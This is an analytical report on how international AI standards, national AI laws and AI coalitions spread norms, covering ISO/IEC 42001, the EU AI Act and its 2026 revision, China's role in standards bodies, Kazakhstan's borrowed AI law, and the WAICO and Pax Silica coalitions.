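### ISO/IEC 42001, a standard that leaves values open

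The best-known product of this process is ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management systems. SC 42 began work on it around 2020, and ISO and IEC published it in December 2023. It requires an organisation to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation has to justify leaving any out. An outside auditor can certify that the organisation meets the standard.

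The auditor certifies the organisation's procedures and doesn't judge whether its models are safe or fair. Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025. A Chinese company whose models refuse to discuss Tiananmen Square could obtain one too, if it managed its risks as the standard requires. This focus on procedures probably helped the standard win support from countries that disagree about what AI should be allowed to do.

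Governments and standards bodies have since used it for different purposes. Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, named it as one of the frameworks companies could base their risk programmes on. In China, officials and companies drew on it for a scheme that grades how well businesses use AI. Huawei, Alibaba Cloud and others began turning that scheme into a national standard in October 2025, according to the *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025) from SESEC, an office that follows Chinese standards work for European standards bodies.

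ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't meet all the quality-management requirements of the EU's AI Act, so the European standards committee wrote a separate document, EN 18286. The committee still sent ISO/IEC 42001 to its members for adoption as an ordinary European standard in November 2025, but following it would not prove that a company was obeying the Act.

### How a voluntary standard gains force

Buyers can make a standard compulsory for anyone who wants their business. If a health ministry accepts bids only from companies with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, its suppliers need one even though no law requires it.

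Trade law gives international standards more weight. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, a government that regulates a product should base its rules on relevant international standards, unless they would be ineffective or inappropriate for its purpose. If another country complains, rules that follow the standard are presumed acceptable unless shown otherwise. A country that gets its preferred test into an international standard therefore gives its exporters an argument against stricter tests elsewhere. The agreement covers goods, so it clearly applies to a robot or a medical scanner but less clearly to a model that customers use over the internet.

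Legislation can give technical standards the most force, and EU legislation relies on them more than most. EU laws typically set out essential requirements and leave the technical detail to "harmonised standards". The European Commission asks a recognised standards organisation to write one, checks the result against the law, and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Companies that follow the standard then have a "presumption of conformity", meaning regulators assume they comply with the requirements it covers.

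Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, which the AI Act treats as high-risk. The Act requires the company to have a quality management system. If the company follows the standard EN 18286, regulators presume it meets this requirement. If it uses its own system instead, it has to show the system is good enough. Most companies will choose the standard, so the people who write it decide much of what the law means in practice.

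### Europe's late standards

JTC 21, a joint committee of two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, is writing the standards meant to put the EU's AI Act into practice. It missed the original deadline of April 2025 and then an extended deadline of August 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. The delay was one reason the EU amended the Act in 2026 and postponed its rules for high-risk systems. The rules for uses such as hiring will now apply from December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2028.

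EN 18286 is the only one of these standards that is finished. CEN and CENELEC adopted it in July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October (Digital Policy Alert). The draft on risk management was open for public comment in Germany until 11 November, according to *AI Risk Management* (2026), a notice from the German standards body DIN. Standards on logging, transparency, human oversight and cybersecurity are also in progress, according to a list from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité.

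To develop standards faster, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 to have a small group of experts finish the six most delayed drafts. The two bodies also decided to skip the final vote on a standard if its public consultation went well (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned this could undermine consensus.

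These experts are hard to identify. About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for JTC 21's meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025. Consumer groups, trade unions and small businesses can send experts and comment on drafts, but they are only observers on the main committee. Euronews (2025) cites an estimate by Corporate Europe Observatory that civil society makes up 9% of the committee. The group, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, argues in *Bias baked in* (2025) that technology companies dominate the work.

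The campaigners have an obvious point of view, but the Commission cannot refute them from its own records. When they asked whom the experts worked for, it replied that it held no documents showing this. Seven Commission officials follow the committee's work but do not vote or draft. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to ensure more transparency (European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)).

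The secrecy makes it hard to tell whose norms the standards will reflect. European legislators chose the requirements, and the Commission can refuse to cite a standard that falls short of them. It has already sent back a draft on cybersecurity for extensive rewriting. But an American company's European subsidiary can send experts through a national standards body, and outsiders can't tell how much of the detail those experts wrote.

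### How much of the work does China lead?

China has become much more active in setting international standards. The Chinese government wants a leading role for economic reasons and for the prestige of a "right to speak" in global forums, as New America's *Chinese Interests Take a Big Seat at the AI Governance Table* explains. In 2025, China's AI standards committee planned to submit more proposals to SC 42, turn Chinese standards into international ones, and take leadership roles in AI governance, trustworthiness and data (SESEC 2025).

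The table gives the main figures, which come mostly from Chinese officials through SESEC. Those officials had reason to present their work as a success. The figures for information technology as a whole are from SESEC's *SAC/TC28 Plenary Meeting* (2025).

| Measure | China | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| SC 42 working groups led, December 2025 | 2 | 5 groups in all |
| SC 42 standards led | 6 published, 5 in progress | ISO credits the committee with 59 standards |
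| International standards led, all information technology | 69 since 2021 | 32 in 2016–2020 |
| Share of contributions to the ITU's standards arm | More than 50% | All other members together submit less than half |

In SC 42, Chinese experts have led roughly a tenth of the published work. Only two of their six documents are full international standards. Two are technical specifications, which are more provisional, and two are technical reports, which contain no requirements. The six documents cover topics such as data quality, measuring how accurately a model classifies things, and whether a human can take control of an automated system.

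China has gained some influence that the United States used to hold. In the early years of the committee (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42), its working group on data covered "big data" and had an American convenor. The group now has a Chinese convenor, but the American National Standards Institute still runs the committee's secretariat.

Counting posts by country can also mislead, because the people who hold them may work for foreign companies. SC 42's chair, Wael Diab, was a senior director at the Chinese company Huawei when he took the post in 2018, even though the committee's secretariat is American. The editors of its two basic texts on AI terminology and machine learning represented Germany and the United Kingdom but worked for the American companies IBM and Microsoft, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024).

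China's position looks much stronger at the ITU. *Competition of regulatory paradigms in the field of AI* (Ramich, Potemkina and Demina, 2026) reports that China submitted more than 50% of the documents the ITU received from members, but it cites a 2022 report, so the figure may be out of date. The figure also covers every subject the ITU deals with, including telephone networks, and counts documents whether or not they were accepted.

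Ramich and colleagues, who work at a Moscow university, also counted keywords in ITU publications to see whose ideas were becoming more prominent. "Human rights" appeared 259 times in a 2024 report, but only 7 and 16 times in two 2025 reports. They read the appearance of the phrase "sovereign AI" in 2025 as a clear sign of Chinese influence.

This evidence is weak because the reports are of different kinds. Those up to 2024 catalogue the whole UN system's AI activities, while one of the two from 2025 is about technical standards, where engineers would mention human rights less often. Sovereignty is also not a specifically Chinese idea, since the same researchers found ten mentions of technological or digital sovereignty in two EU strategies from 2025.

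### Facial recognition at the ITU

In December 2019 the Financial Times reported, from leaked documents, that Chinese companies including ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were proposing ITU standards for facial recognition, video monitoring and the surveillance of cities and vehicles. Critics of China cite this case most often. Human rights lawyers complained that the proposals went beyond technical specifications and amounted to policy recommendations. The paper also noted that developing countries in Africa, the Middle East and Asia often adopt ITU standards as policy.

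The ITU has approved some voluntary standards for video surveillance. They could help Chinese companies, since a city that asks for equipment meeting a standard will find it easiest to buy from the companies that wrote the standard. They could also spread norms through emulation, by making mass surveillance look like an ordinary municipal service.

But Chinese companies did not need the standards to sell surveillance systems, because governments facing unrest were already looking for such systems. Governments that dislike the technology can still restrict it, as the EU did when it banned most live facial recognition by police in public places. The case is clear evidence that Chinese companies tried to write rules for surveillance in a UN agency, but much weaker evidence that they changed what any government was willing to do.

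### Is China steering standards towards state control?

Those who think so can point to the ITU proposals, China's stated ambitions and the growing number of posts it holds. They can add that a standard may favour state control through what it omits. If Chinese experts kept privacy safeguards out of a video analysis standard, the document would look neutral but still suit the police.

The other reading is that China takes part more in the standards bodies but has done little to distort them. In 2024 the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, judged that China did not dominate them and that there was "limited evidence to date of undue influence". It thought China might be able to block standards that reflected democratic norms but not replace them with its own.

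Two developments bear on this judgement, though neither settles it. The first is that China leads the drafting of an SC 42 document on the risks of generative AI, where one would most expect to find Chinese political restrictions. In December 2025, SESEC observed a meeting in China about a national standard on the same subject, which some of the same people were drafting. An expert from Alibaba Cloud said the drafters would borrow the international document's framework, but that its technical specifications were unlikely to apply directly in China. The drafters expected to change so much that the Chinese text would not count as an adoption of the international one.

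China would have had less need for a different national standard if it had succeeded in writing its own content rules into the international one. It seems to be using SC 42 for what other countries will accept and keeping its specific requirements for Chinese law. Many of the Chinese experts even wanted to publish the national standard first, without waiting for international approval.

The second concerns data quality. In 2024 JTC 21 voted to start adopting a series of international data standards directly as European standards. Chinese experts had led the fourth part of that series, which gave them real influence over a technical method in a bloc made up mostly of liberal democracies. But Europeans would hardly have voted for it if it had also contained a norm of state control, such as China's domestic limit on "illegal and negative" training data.

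The second reading therefore fits the evidence better, at least for ISO and IEC. But evidence of distortion could be scarce partly because few people can look for it. Standards bodies keep their drafts confidential, and to show that somebody had removed a safeguard, a researcher would need to compare successive drafts and know who asked for each change.

The voting rules also suggest that Lowy overestimated China's power to block standards. One country cannot defeat a draft in SC 42 alone, although a convenor or a persistent objector can slow it down. China has a better chance of blocking one at the ITU, where members normally decide by consensus and many governments share its emphasis on sovereignty.

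Europe is also writing its own standards on the most sensitive subjects. JTC 21 declined to write its standards on risk management and trustworthiness jointly with ISO and IEC, because of "the specificities of the European context". Both Europe and China use international standards for terminology, data and measurement, and write their own where the text has to reflect their laws. International standards may therefore contain few contested norms, whoever leads the drafting.

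### American policy and the tests outside the formal bodies

The United States has traditionally let companies lead its standards work, with technical help from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency with no regulatory power. NIST's voluntary guide to managing AI risk, published in 2023, became a common reference for companies and legislators.

The Trump administration has made standards a more openly national project. In June 2025 it renamed NIST's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to work for American dominance of international AI standards and guard against burdensome foreign regulation. NIST has also begun writing "zero drafts", early texts on subjects such as testing and documentation that it can give to a standards body after gathering comments. This is a sensible way to gain influence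 because committees tend to keep much of the text they start from.

For frontier models, though, the formal standards bodies have produced little. By October 2026 the European Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models. It instead directs developers to a code of practice, which doesn't give them a presumption of conformity. The methods developers use to test for dangerous abilities come from the companies themselves, from evaluators such as METR, and from government institutes such as CAISI and its British counterpart, which publishes its testing software for anyone to use.

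Some of these methods are becoming standards, in the sense that several organisations now run similar tests for hacking skills or help with biological weapons. They have not agreed on what result should stop a release, though that would matter most as a norm. But the law is starting to give common practice some weight. California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they take account of national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". If most developers settle on the same test, a regulator could come to expect it from the rest, even if no national body has voted on it.

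An informal method can also become a formal standard. MLCommons, an industry group that publishes AI benchmarks, has a liaison arrangement with SC 42 that gives it access to the committee's documents. If an international standard included its tests, methods that came mostly from American companies would gain that standard's authority.

China is building its own system of tests. In December 2025 it published three national standards for large models, including one on testing and evaluation, to support its regulations on generative AI. The German company Siemens was the only foreign business that helped write any of them. A Chinese standards official described the aim as a "closed-loop" industry in which chips, models and testing methods all come from China.

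A third country that buys from both sides might then have to decide whose test results to accept, especially if China sets up the mutual recognition platforms it has proposed. A ministry that accepted a Chinese certificate covering only cyberattacks or dangerous chemistry would learn something useful about the model and give up very little. But if the certificate also covered politically "negative" content, the ministry could end up applying a Chinese norm through its purchasing rules.

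## Whose AI laws other countries copy

A government that copies another country's AI law goes further than one that buys its products or accepts its test certificates, because the foreign rules then bind its own people. Copying is also easier to check than most kinds of influence, since anyone can compare two laws. Legislators seem to borrow more from the EU's AI Act than from any other text. But Kazakhstan's law, one of the clearest copies, leaves out several of the Act's limits on the police.

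### The Brussels effect

Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* distinguishes three ways a European law can have influence abroad. The EU can apply it directly to foreign companies whose AI affects people in Europe. Companies can choose to follow it in other markets too, which Bradford calls the de facto Brussels effect. Other legislatures can also write similar laws, which she calls the de jure effect.

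The de facto effect depends mainly on companies not wanting to split their products by region, and cost is only one reason to avoid splitting them. Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, adds that engineers may struggle to separate users by country. Some decisions can't legally be split, since two companies can't merge in one country and stay separate in another. A company may also not want customers elsewhere to notice that Europeans get better protection.

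The effect can be partial. *The Beijing Effect*, by the legal scholars Erie and Streinz, recounts that when the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), took effect in 2018, Facebook first moved 1.5 billion non-European users out of the law's reach. The company later endorsed the GDPR as a global standard and offered matching privacy settings everywhere, though not by default.

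Some governments copy European laws in response to lobbying by companies that already comply. The EU also offers technical help, and its laws are detailed and available in many languages, so a ministry with few lawyers can adapt one with little work. Only this copying, known as the de jure effect, involves another government accepting anything, and a ministry that copies a law to avoid drafting its own hasn't necessarily changed its views on rights.

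The EU hoped for both effects. When member governments approved the AI Act in 2024, they announced that it "can set a global standard" (quoted in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*). The best figure on companies so far comes from the Thomson Reuters Foundation, which analysed data on 2,973 of them. Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules from Washington to Tokyo* (2026) reports that 47% of the companies citing the Act had their headquarters outside the EU. This is limited evidence of influence abroad, because it doesn't show what share of non-European companies cite the Act. A company might also mention the Act only because it sells in Europe, and change nothing elsewhere. The foundation describes the effect as visible but "not yet broad-based".

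Before the Act became law, Siegmann and Anderljung tentatively predicted both effects in *How EU regulation will impact the global AI market* (2022). The Act's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring don't apply yet, so nobody can properly test the prediction for those uses.

### The Beijing effect

Erie and Streinz coined "Beijing effect" for a different kind of influence, in which China shapes how other countries govern data mainly by supplying their infrastructure. They were dissatisfied with the usual account, "digital authoritarianism", in which China exports its system of control along with its technology. That account assumes there is one Chinese model, that non-democracies are interchangeable, and that buyers simply take what China gives them.

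Countries that buy Chinese digital infrastructure say they want cables, antennas and data centres, which Chinese companies provide, and control over data inside their borders. China calls this control "data sovereignty" and defends it in international bodies, which makes it more respectable. The buyers copy very little Chinese legal text. China influences them through construction contracts, equipment and non-binding agreements between governments.

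Erie and Streinz's main case is Pakistan, where they interviewed people between 2017 and 2020. Chinese companies were working on "safe city" surveillance projects there, and Pakistan's new data rules put national security ahead of citizens' privacy, much as China's do. They don't think Pakistan simply copied China. They also think data sovereignty is an illusion for most developing countries, because governments can't really control their data without controlling the equipment, and the Chinese suppliers answer in varying degrees to the Communist Party.

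The same thing could happen with AI. Suppose a health ministry runs its chatbot in a new Chinese-built data centre inside the country. A law that keeps patient records in the country is now easy to obey, so the government passes one. This moves the country closer to China's way of governing data, even though the government hasn't copied a Chinese statute.

AI may also let Chinese rules spread in the way Bradford described for European ones. Before ChatGPT, Erie and Streinz thought China's data rules lacked the features that make companies apply a law worldwide. Bradford added that companies avoided applying China's online speech rules elsewhere because customers there would not accept them. But a language model is hard to split by region. A Chinese developer that trains a model to satisfy the censors usually publishes the same weights for everyone, so foreign users get some of the refusals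 too, without their governments having to agree.

### What the EU's AI Act requires after its revision

The AI Act regulates AI mostly by what people use it for. It bans a short list of practices, such as social scoring. For high-risk uses, including hiring, credit and policing, it requires risk management, good data, records and human oversight. Companies must tell people when they are talking to a chatbot, and must label deepfakes. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, respect copyright and summarise their training data. Developers of the most capable models must also test for serious risks. The Act adds few or no duties for most other AI.

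The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July in response to delays in setting up national authorities and to the late technical standards. The table shows the main dates, as given in the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

| Rule | Original start | Start after the revision |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on social scoring, manipulation and other practices | February 2025 | Unchanged |
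| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Chatbot notices and deepfake labels | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI output, for systems already on sale | August 2026 | December 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | December 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and policing | August 2026 | December 2027 |
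| High-risk AI inside regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |

The revision also lightened some duties. Companies must still take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient. Most of the high-risk rules no longer apply directly to machinery, which has its own safety law. Somewhat larger companies now qualify for paperwork relief that the Act had reserved for small ones.

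But overall, the revision delayed the Act more than it weakened it. Legislators rejected the Commission's proposal to let companies stop registering systems they had themselves judged not to be high-risk. They also gave the EU's AI Office sole authority over systems whose maker also built the underlying model, except in areas such as policing and finance. The new ban on "nudifier" apps also covers general image generators whose makers fail to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable misuse.

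### China's rules

China has no single AI law. Its government writes narrow rules as problems come up, according to *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance* (Qiao-Franco and van Beek, 2025).

China's 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms let users switch off personalised recommendations and limit how delivery platforms can treat their drivers. The 2022 rules on "deep synthesis" require providers to label deepfakes. Under the interim measures of 2023, public generative AI services must not produce content that threatens state power or national unity, and services that could sway public opinion need a security assessment. Since September 2025, AI-generated content has needed both a visible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata.

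The State Council, China's cabinet, planned in both 2023 and 2024 to send a general AI law to the legislature. Chinese scholars had drafted model laws, but by April 2025 the State Council had given economic problems priority over a general law. A foreign parliament that wanted to copy China's approach would therefore have to assemble it from several regulations. This could be one reason Chinese influence is harder to find in other countries' statutes.

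### Kazakhstan borrows from several places

Kazakhstan is an electoral autocracy that belongs to both Pax Silica and WAICO. Its AI law, *On Artificial Intelligence* (2025), took effect in January 2026. The table compares its bans with those in the original AI Act.

| Practice | EU | Kazakhstan |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | Banned | Banned |
| Exploiting people's age, disability or social situation | Banned | Banned |
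| Social scoring | Banned if it leads to unjustified or unrelated harm | Banned, except where national law allows it |
| Inferring race, politics or religion from biometric data | Banned, with narrow exceptions | Banned if the purpose is discrimination |
| Emotion recognition | Banned at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons | Banned without consent, except where national law allows it |
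| Live facial recognition by police in public places | Banned, with exceptions | No specific ban |
| Predicting crimes from a person's profile alone | Banned | No specific ban |
| Scraping faces from the internet to build databases | Banned | No specific ban |
| Producing output that national law prohibits | No general ban | Banned |

Kazakhstan very likely copied its ban on social scoring from the EU's. Both laws refer to judging people "over a certain period of time" by their social behaviour or personal characteristics. Those characteristics may be "known, inferred or predicted" in the EU's law and "known, assumed or predicted" in the English translation of Kazakhstan's. Kazakhstan also lets developers train AI on published works unless the owner objects in machine-readable form, which closely resembles a 2019 EU copyright rule.

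Kazakhstan did not copy the bans that most directly restrain the police, and it added exceptions that let its legislature permit social scoring and emotion recognition. It has adopted some European norms about what companies may do to people, but not the norm that the law should also limit the state's use of AI.

Other parts of the law look more European than they are. Kazakhstan sorts AI into minimal, medium and high risk, but it bases these levels on what would happen if the system broke down or stopped. A hiring program that rejected women would be high-risk in the EU because of what it does, but could easily rank lower in Kazakhstan because switching it off would cause no emergency. Owners also classify their own systems.

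Kazakhstan's definition of AI may come from Russia. The Institute of Parliamentarism's *Предложения и рекомендации по проектам Законов Республики Казахстан «Об искусственном интеллекте»*, which comments on the draft law, cites a 2020 Russian law that defines AI by its ability to imitate human cognition and achieve comparable results. The final Kazakh definition is close to the Russian one, but the institute's comments may not be the reason, since it recommended somewhat different wording.

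Kazakhstan's labelling rule requires both a visible warning and a machine-readable mark. The EU and China both have similar rules, so these requirements don't show whom Kazakhstan followed.

Kazakhstan's legislators had studied the EU's approach. *Draft Law of the Republic of Kazakhstan "On Artificial Intelligence"*, by the law firm GRATA International, says that the AI Act partly served as a foundation for the draft. But Astana Hub's *Kazakhstan forms the rules of the game for artificial intelligence* reports that in the parliamentary debate of May 2025, deputies heard Europe's experience cited as a warning that rigid rules drive research away. The EU's high-risk rules did not yet apply to anyone, so the warning was based more on European arguments than on the rules' results.

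### Vietnam, South Korea, Japan and Brazil

Vietnam, a one-party state, drafted an AI law that mirrors the EU's risk-based framework, according to Yoo and Dinh (2025) in *AI ambitions test Vietnam's balance between innovation, state control*. The draft went further by requiring every foreign AI provider to have a local legal representative and by tightening state control over data and infrastructure. According to VietNamNet's *AI law draft sets out strict penalties and fake content warnings*, the version that went to the National Assembly in November 2025 had four risk levels, the highest being "unacceptable", a label European officials also use.

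Vietnamese officials don't seem to have publicly acknowledged the borrowing. A deputy minister credited no foreign law when he presented the draft's principles that September, judging by VietnamPlus' *Vietnam moves towards comprehensive legal framework for AI* (2025). The same article reports that Australia's national science agency helped Vietnam write its 2024 guidelines on responsible AI, so Europe was not the only liberal source. The law took effect on 1 March 2026, but the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins notes that the government still had to finish its list of high-risk systems, which will determine much of the law's effect.

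South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, has a category of "high-impact" AI that covers areas such as health care, hiring and loans, and resembles the EU's high-risk category. But the law bans no uses of AI, and its largest fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. It adds safety duties for models that took at least 10²⁶ computing operations to train, the same threshold as in two American measures, the Biden administration's 2023 order on AI and California's SB 53. The EU presumes serious risks from 10²⁵.

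Japan took its own approach with a 2025 law that promotes AI, lets the government investigate problems and give advice, and has no risk categories, bans or fines. Brazil's bill is much closer to the EU's Act, with categories for excessive and high risk and rights for people affected by AI decisions. The Senate passed it in December 2024, but *Парламентське дослідження щодо законодавчої регламентації використання технологій штучного інтелекту в державах світу* (Research Service of the Verkhovna Rada of Ukraine, 2026) still included it among pending bills.

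### What a count of similar laws can show

*Burying the Brussels Effect*, published by the think tank CEPA, gives one of the most sceptical counts. It finds two laws in Peru that echo the AI Act, and similar drafts only in Canada and Brazil. Canada's draft lapsed in January 2025. The count leaves out South Korea, Vietnam and Kazakhstan, so it is either out of date or uses a strict definition of similarity. Schwab and colleagues' study of twenty jurisdictions found that governments had borrowed only some of the EU's categories.

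Both studies compare the features of laws rather than their wording. A text comparison would pick up Kazakhstan's clause on social scoring, but it would also pick up words like "transparency" and "accountability", which many governments could have taken from the OECD or UNESCO. It would probably give Kazakhstan a high score for the bans it copied, and the score wouldn't show that the limits on the police were missing.

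Dates don't show who copied whom either. The European Commission proposed the AI Act's rule on labelling deepfakes in April 2021, before China published its own. But China's rule took effect in January 2023, more than a year and a half before the AI Act entered into force. Both governments were probably reacting to the same fake videos.

### Have delay and American pressure ended the Brussels effect?

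People who think so can point out that the EU postponed its rules under pressure from industry. Other governments have less reason to copy a law that the EU is still rewriting. The United States has also made copying it riskier. CSIS's *The New Containment Doctrine* recounts that in August 2025 President Trump threatened extra tariffs on countries with "digital taxes, legislation or regulations". ECFR's *Thrown under the omnibus* reports that in November Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the EU it would get relief from 50% tariffs on its steel and aluminium only if it weakened its digital laws. A Commission vice-president called this blackmail.

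The reply is that American pressure has changed less than it seems. Lutnick was complaining about the EU's laws on digital competition and online platforms, not the AI Act. CEPA's *Is the Brussels Effect Fading?* notes that the Commission left both laws out of its simplification package, and opened three investigations under the competition law the day before it published the package. CSIS suspects that Washington acted so urgently because it thought the Brussels effect was speeding up. American officials could be wrong about that, but they would be unlikely to threaten tariffs over laws they expected no other country to copy.

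Bradford (2025) argues that America's retreat from regulation is an opportunity for Europe, and lists Australia, Brazil, Canada and India as countries working on AI laws. But Canada's bill had already lapsed when she wrote, and by the end of 2025 Australia and India had both chosen to rely mainly on existing law. Meanwhile, two non-liberal states, Kazakhstan and Vietnam, passed AI laws with European features. Vietnam's legislature passed its law in December 2025, weeks after the European Commission proposed postponing Europe's own rules.

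The Brussels effect persists, at least for legislation, but it has become more selective, and some of the governments most willing to copy European law are not liberal. American tariffs should discourage copying more in countries that sell a lot to the United States than in Kazakhstan. European influence over companies is harder to judge until the EU enforces its high-risk rules. A further delay in 2027 would damage that influence more than the first delay did, because it would suggest that Europe can't make the rules work.

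### When a democracy's law suits a censor

European law can also help governments that want more control over speech. Germany's 2017 law on social media required companies to remove illegal content quickly and appoint a representative in the country. *How Authoritarian Value Systems Undermine Global AI Governance* (Diya, 2024) cites research by the think tank Justitia, which found that the law had served as a template for censorship in 13 countries. Independent courts limit what German officials can do with such a law, but where courts are weak, police can threaten a company's representative with arrest.

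Diya worries that the AI Act could be misused in the same way. The Act requires some foreign providers to appoint a representative. It also bans manipulative techniques, and a government could use such a ban against any chatbot whose answers it disliked. This was hypothetical when she wrote in July 2024, but Kazakhstan now has a ban on manipulation, and Vietnam's draft would have required all foreign providers to appoint a representative. Neither provision proves bad intent, but if officials used them to control speech, these countries would have copied Europe's text without adopting the norm behind it.

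Democracies can also adopt state-centred rules without help from China. In March 2024 India issued an advisory telling companies to get government permission before releasing "unreliable" AI models to the public. This followed a dispute over how Google's chatbot Gemini had answered when asked whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. The advisory was not legally binding, and the government dropped the permission requirement within weeks.

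Diya calls India and Brazil democracies, then lists both among "authoritarian and hybrid regimes" a page later. V-Dem puts one country in each group. However the two are classified, nothing in her account suggests that China was involved. If India had kept the requirement, it would have looked a lot like China's security assessments, even though it began with a quarrel between the Indian government and an American company.

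## Which AI coalitions and UN processes states join

Kazakhstan, which borrowed parts of its AI law from Europe, joined the American-led AI coalition Pax Silica in June 2026 and the Chinese-led WAICO three weeks later. It seems to be the only country in both. By November, 38 countries had signed WAICO's founding agreement, while 26 countries and the EU belonged to Pax Silica. About 130 of the UN's 193 members had joined neither, though 20 of those are in the EU, which joined Pax Silica as a bloc.

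A government that signs on to a coalition wants something from it, but its signature is weak evidence that it has accepted a norm, especially if the coalition requires little of its members.

### What WAICO asks of its members

Representatives of 29 countries signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. It is supposed to follow the purposes of the UN Charter, promote cooperation and global governance on AI, and steer the technology in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a group of mostly ex-Soviet communications authorities, lists more practical functions: harmonising technical standards, helping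 AI systems work together and supporting open-source software.

Almost any government could endorse these aims. The ministry does not explain how members will vote, who will pay, or whether WAICO can require anything of them, and China's influence will depend on those details. If members decide by consensus, Brazil could block a text it thought hostile to human rights. If China pays for most of the staff, it could shape the agenda without extra votes. Harmonised standards will matter little if members can ignore them.

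Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026)). The total had reportedly reached 38 by mid-August, and ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun gave the same figure on 9 November, according to Xinhua's Chinese service. Many governments have shown interest without committing. Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) counts official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations at the conference where China launched WAICO.

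A state that signs a treaty of this kind normally isn't bound until it ratifies the treaty. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November (Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026)), and Guo said China was the first member to do so. He also described WAICO as an organisation its members were still setting up. Nearly four months after the ceremony, the agreement had 38 signatories, and only China had ratified it.

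### Pax Silica and the AI Opportunity Statement

Seven countries launched Pax Silica in Washington on 12 December 2025. Its members want secure supplies of the minerals, energy, chips and data centres that AI needs, and fewer "coercive dependencies", which mainly means less dependence on China. The State Department coordinates the coalition. Early in 2026 the American government announced plans to put $250 million into a consortium that would invest in energy and minerals.

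The founding declaration is not binding. Members get access to shared investment opportunities, and the United States encourages them to start joint projects and coordinate their export controls, according to The Next Web's *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose*. The 35 signatories of the June 2026 AI Opportunity Statement commit to even less. They agree with the United States on a "common purpose" and a "shared vision" for AI.

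| | WAICO | Pax Silica | AI Opportunity Statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Treaty that each member ratifies | Non-binding declaration | Symbolic statement |
| Purpose | Cooperation, access and governance | Secure AI supply chains | Shared vision with the United States |
| Size | 38 signatories | 26 countries and the EU | 35 signatories |
| Direction | Headquarters in Shanghai; no voting rules announced | US State Department coordinates | US State Department sponsors |
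| Money | No budget announced | Investment by governments and companies | None |
| Power over members | None announced | No legal power, but the United States can offer or withhold projects | None |

WAICO is the more formal of the two coalitions, but Pax Silica probably has more power over its members for now. The United States can offer chips, capital and customers, and can favour governments that cooperate. China has so far promised WAICO's members training places and AI centres, which are welcome but give it little leverage.

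### Democracies and autocracies in each coalition

The next table sorts the members by regime type. It covers 22 of WAICO's 38 signatories and all the Pax Silica countries, including the Netherlands, which takes part but hasn't signed the declaration. Most of the 16 WAICO signatories left out are African. The sorting is approximate, and V-Dem's classification would put several countries from the middle row in the bottom one.

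| Regime type | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Democracies | Argentina, Australia, Chile, Costa Rica, Finland, Germany, Greece, Israel, Italy, Japan, Netherlands, Norway, Panama, Paraguay, Portugal, South Korea, Sweden, United Kingdom, United States | Brazil, Dominica |
| Disputed cases | El Salvador, India, Philippines, Singapore | Georgia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Serbia |
| Autocracies | Kazakhstan, Qatar, United Arab Emirates | Belarus, Brunei, China, Cuba, Iran, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Russia, Sudan, Tajikistan, Tanzania, Togo, Uzbekistan, Venezuela, Vietnam |

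Regime type predicts membership better than the exceptions suggest. Nineteen of the 26 Pax Silica countries are democracies, compared with two of the 22 WAICO signatories. No country that V-Dem rates as a liberal democracy has signed WAICO; some have joined Pax Silica and others have joined neither. Both groups include other kinds of state.

But the exceptions are large countries. India has more people than all the other Pax Silica countries combined, so whether most people in the American-led coalition live in a democracy depends on which index one uses to classify India. In the other coalition, Brazil and Indonesia both hold competitive elections and together have about 500 million people.

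Membership in each coalition has little to do with whether a state holds elections. Qatar and the UAE can offer Pax Silica cheap energy and capital, and Kazakhstan can offer minerals. Independent courts in the country that mines a metal don't make the supply chain work better. WAICO is open to any state and appeals most to governments that want technology and training. Brazil can want these without sharing China's views on censorship.

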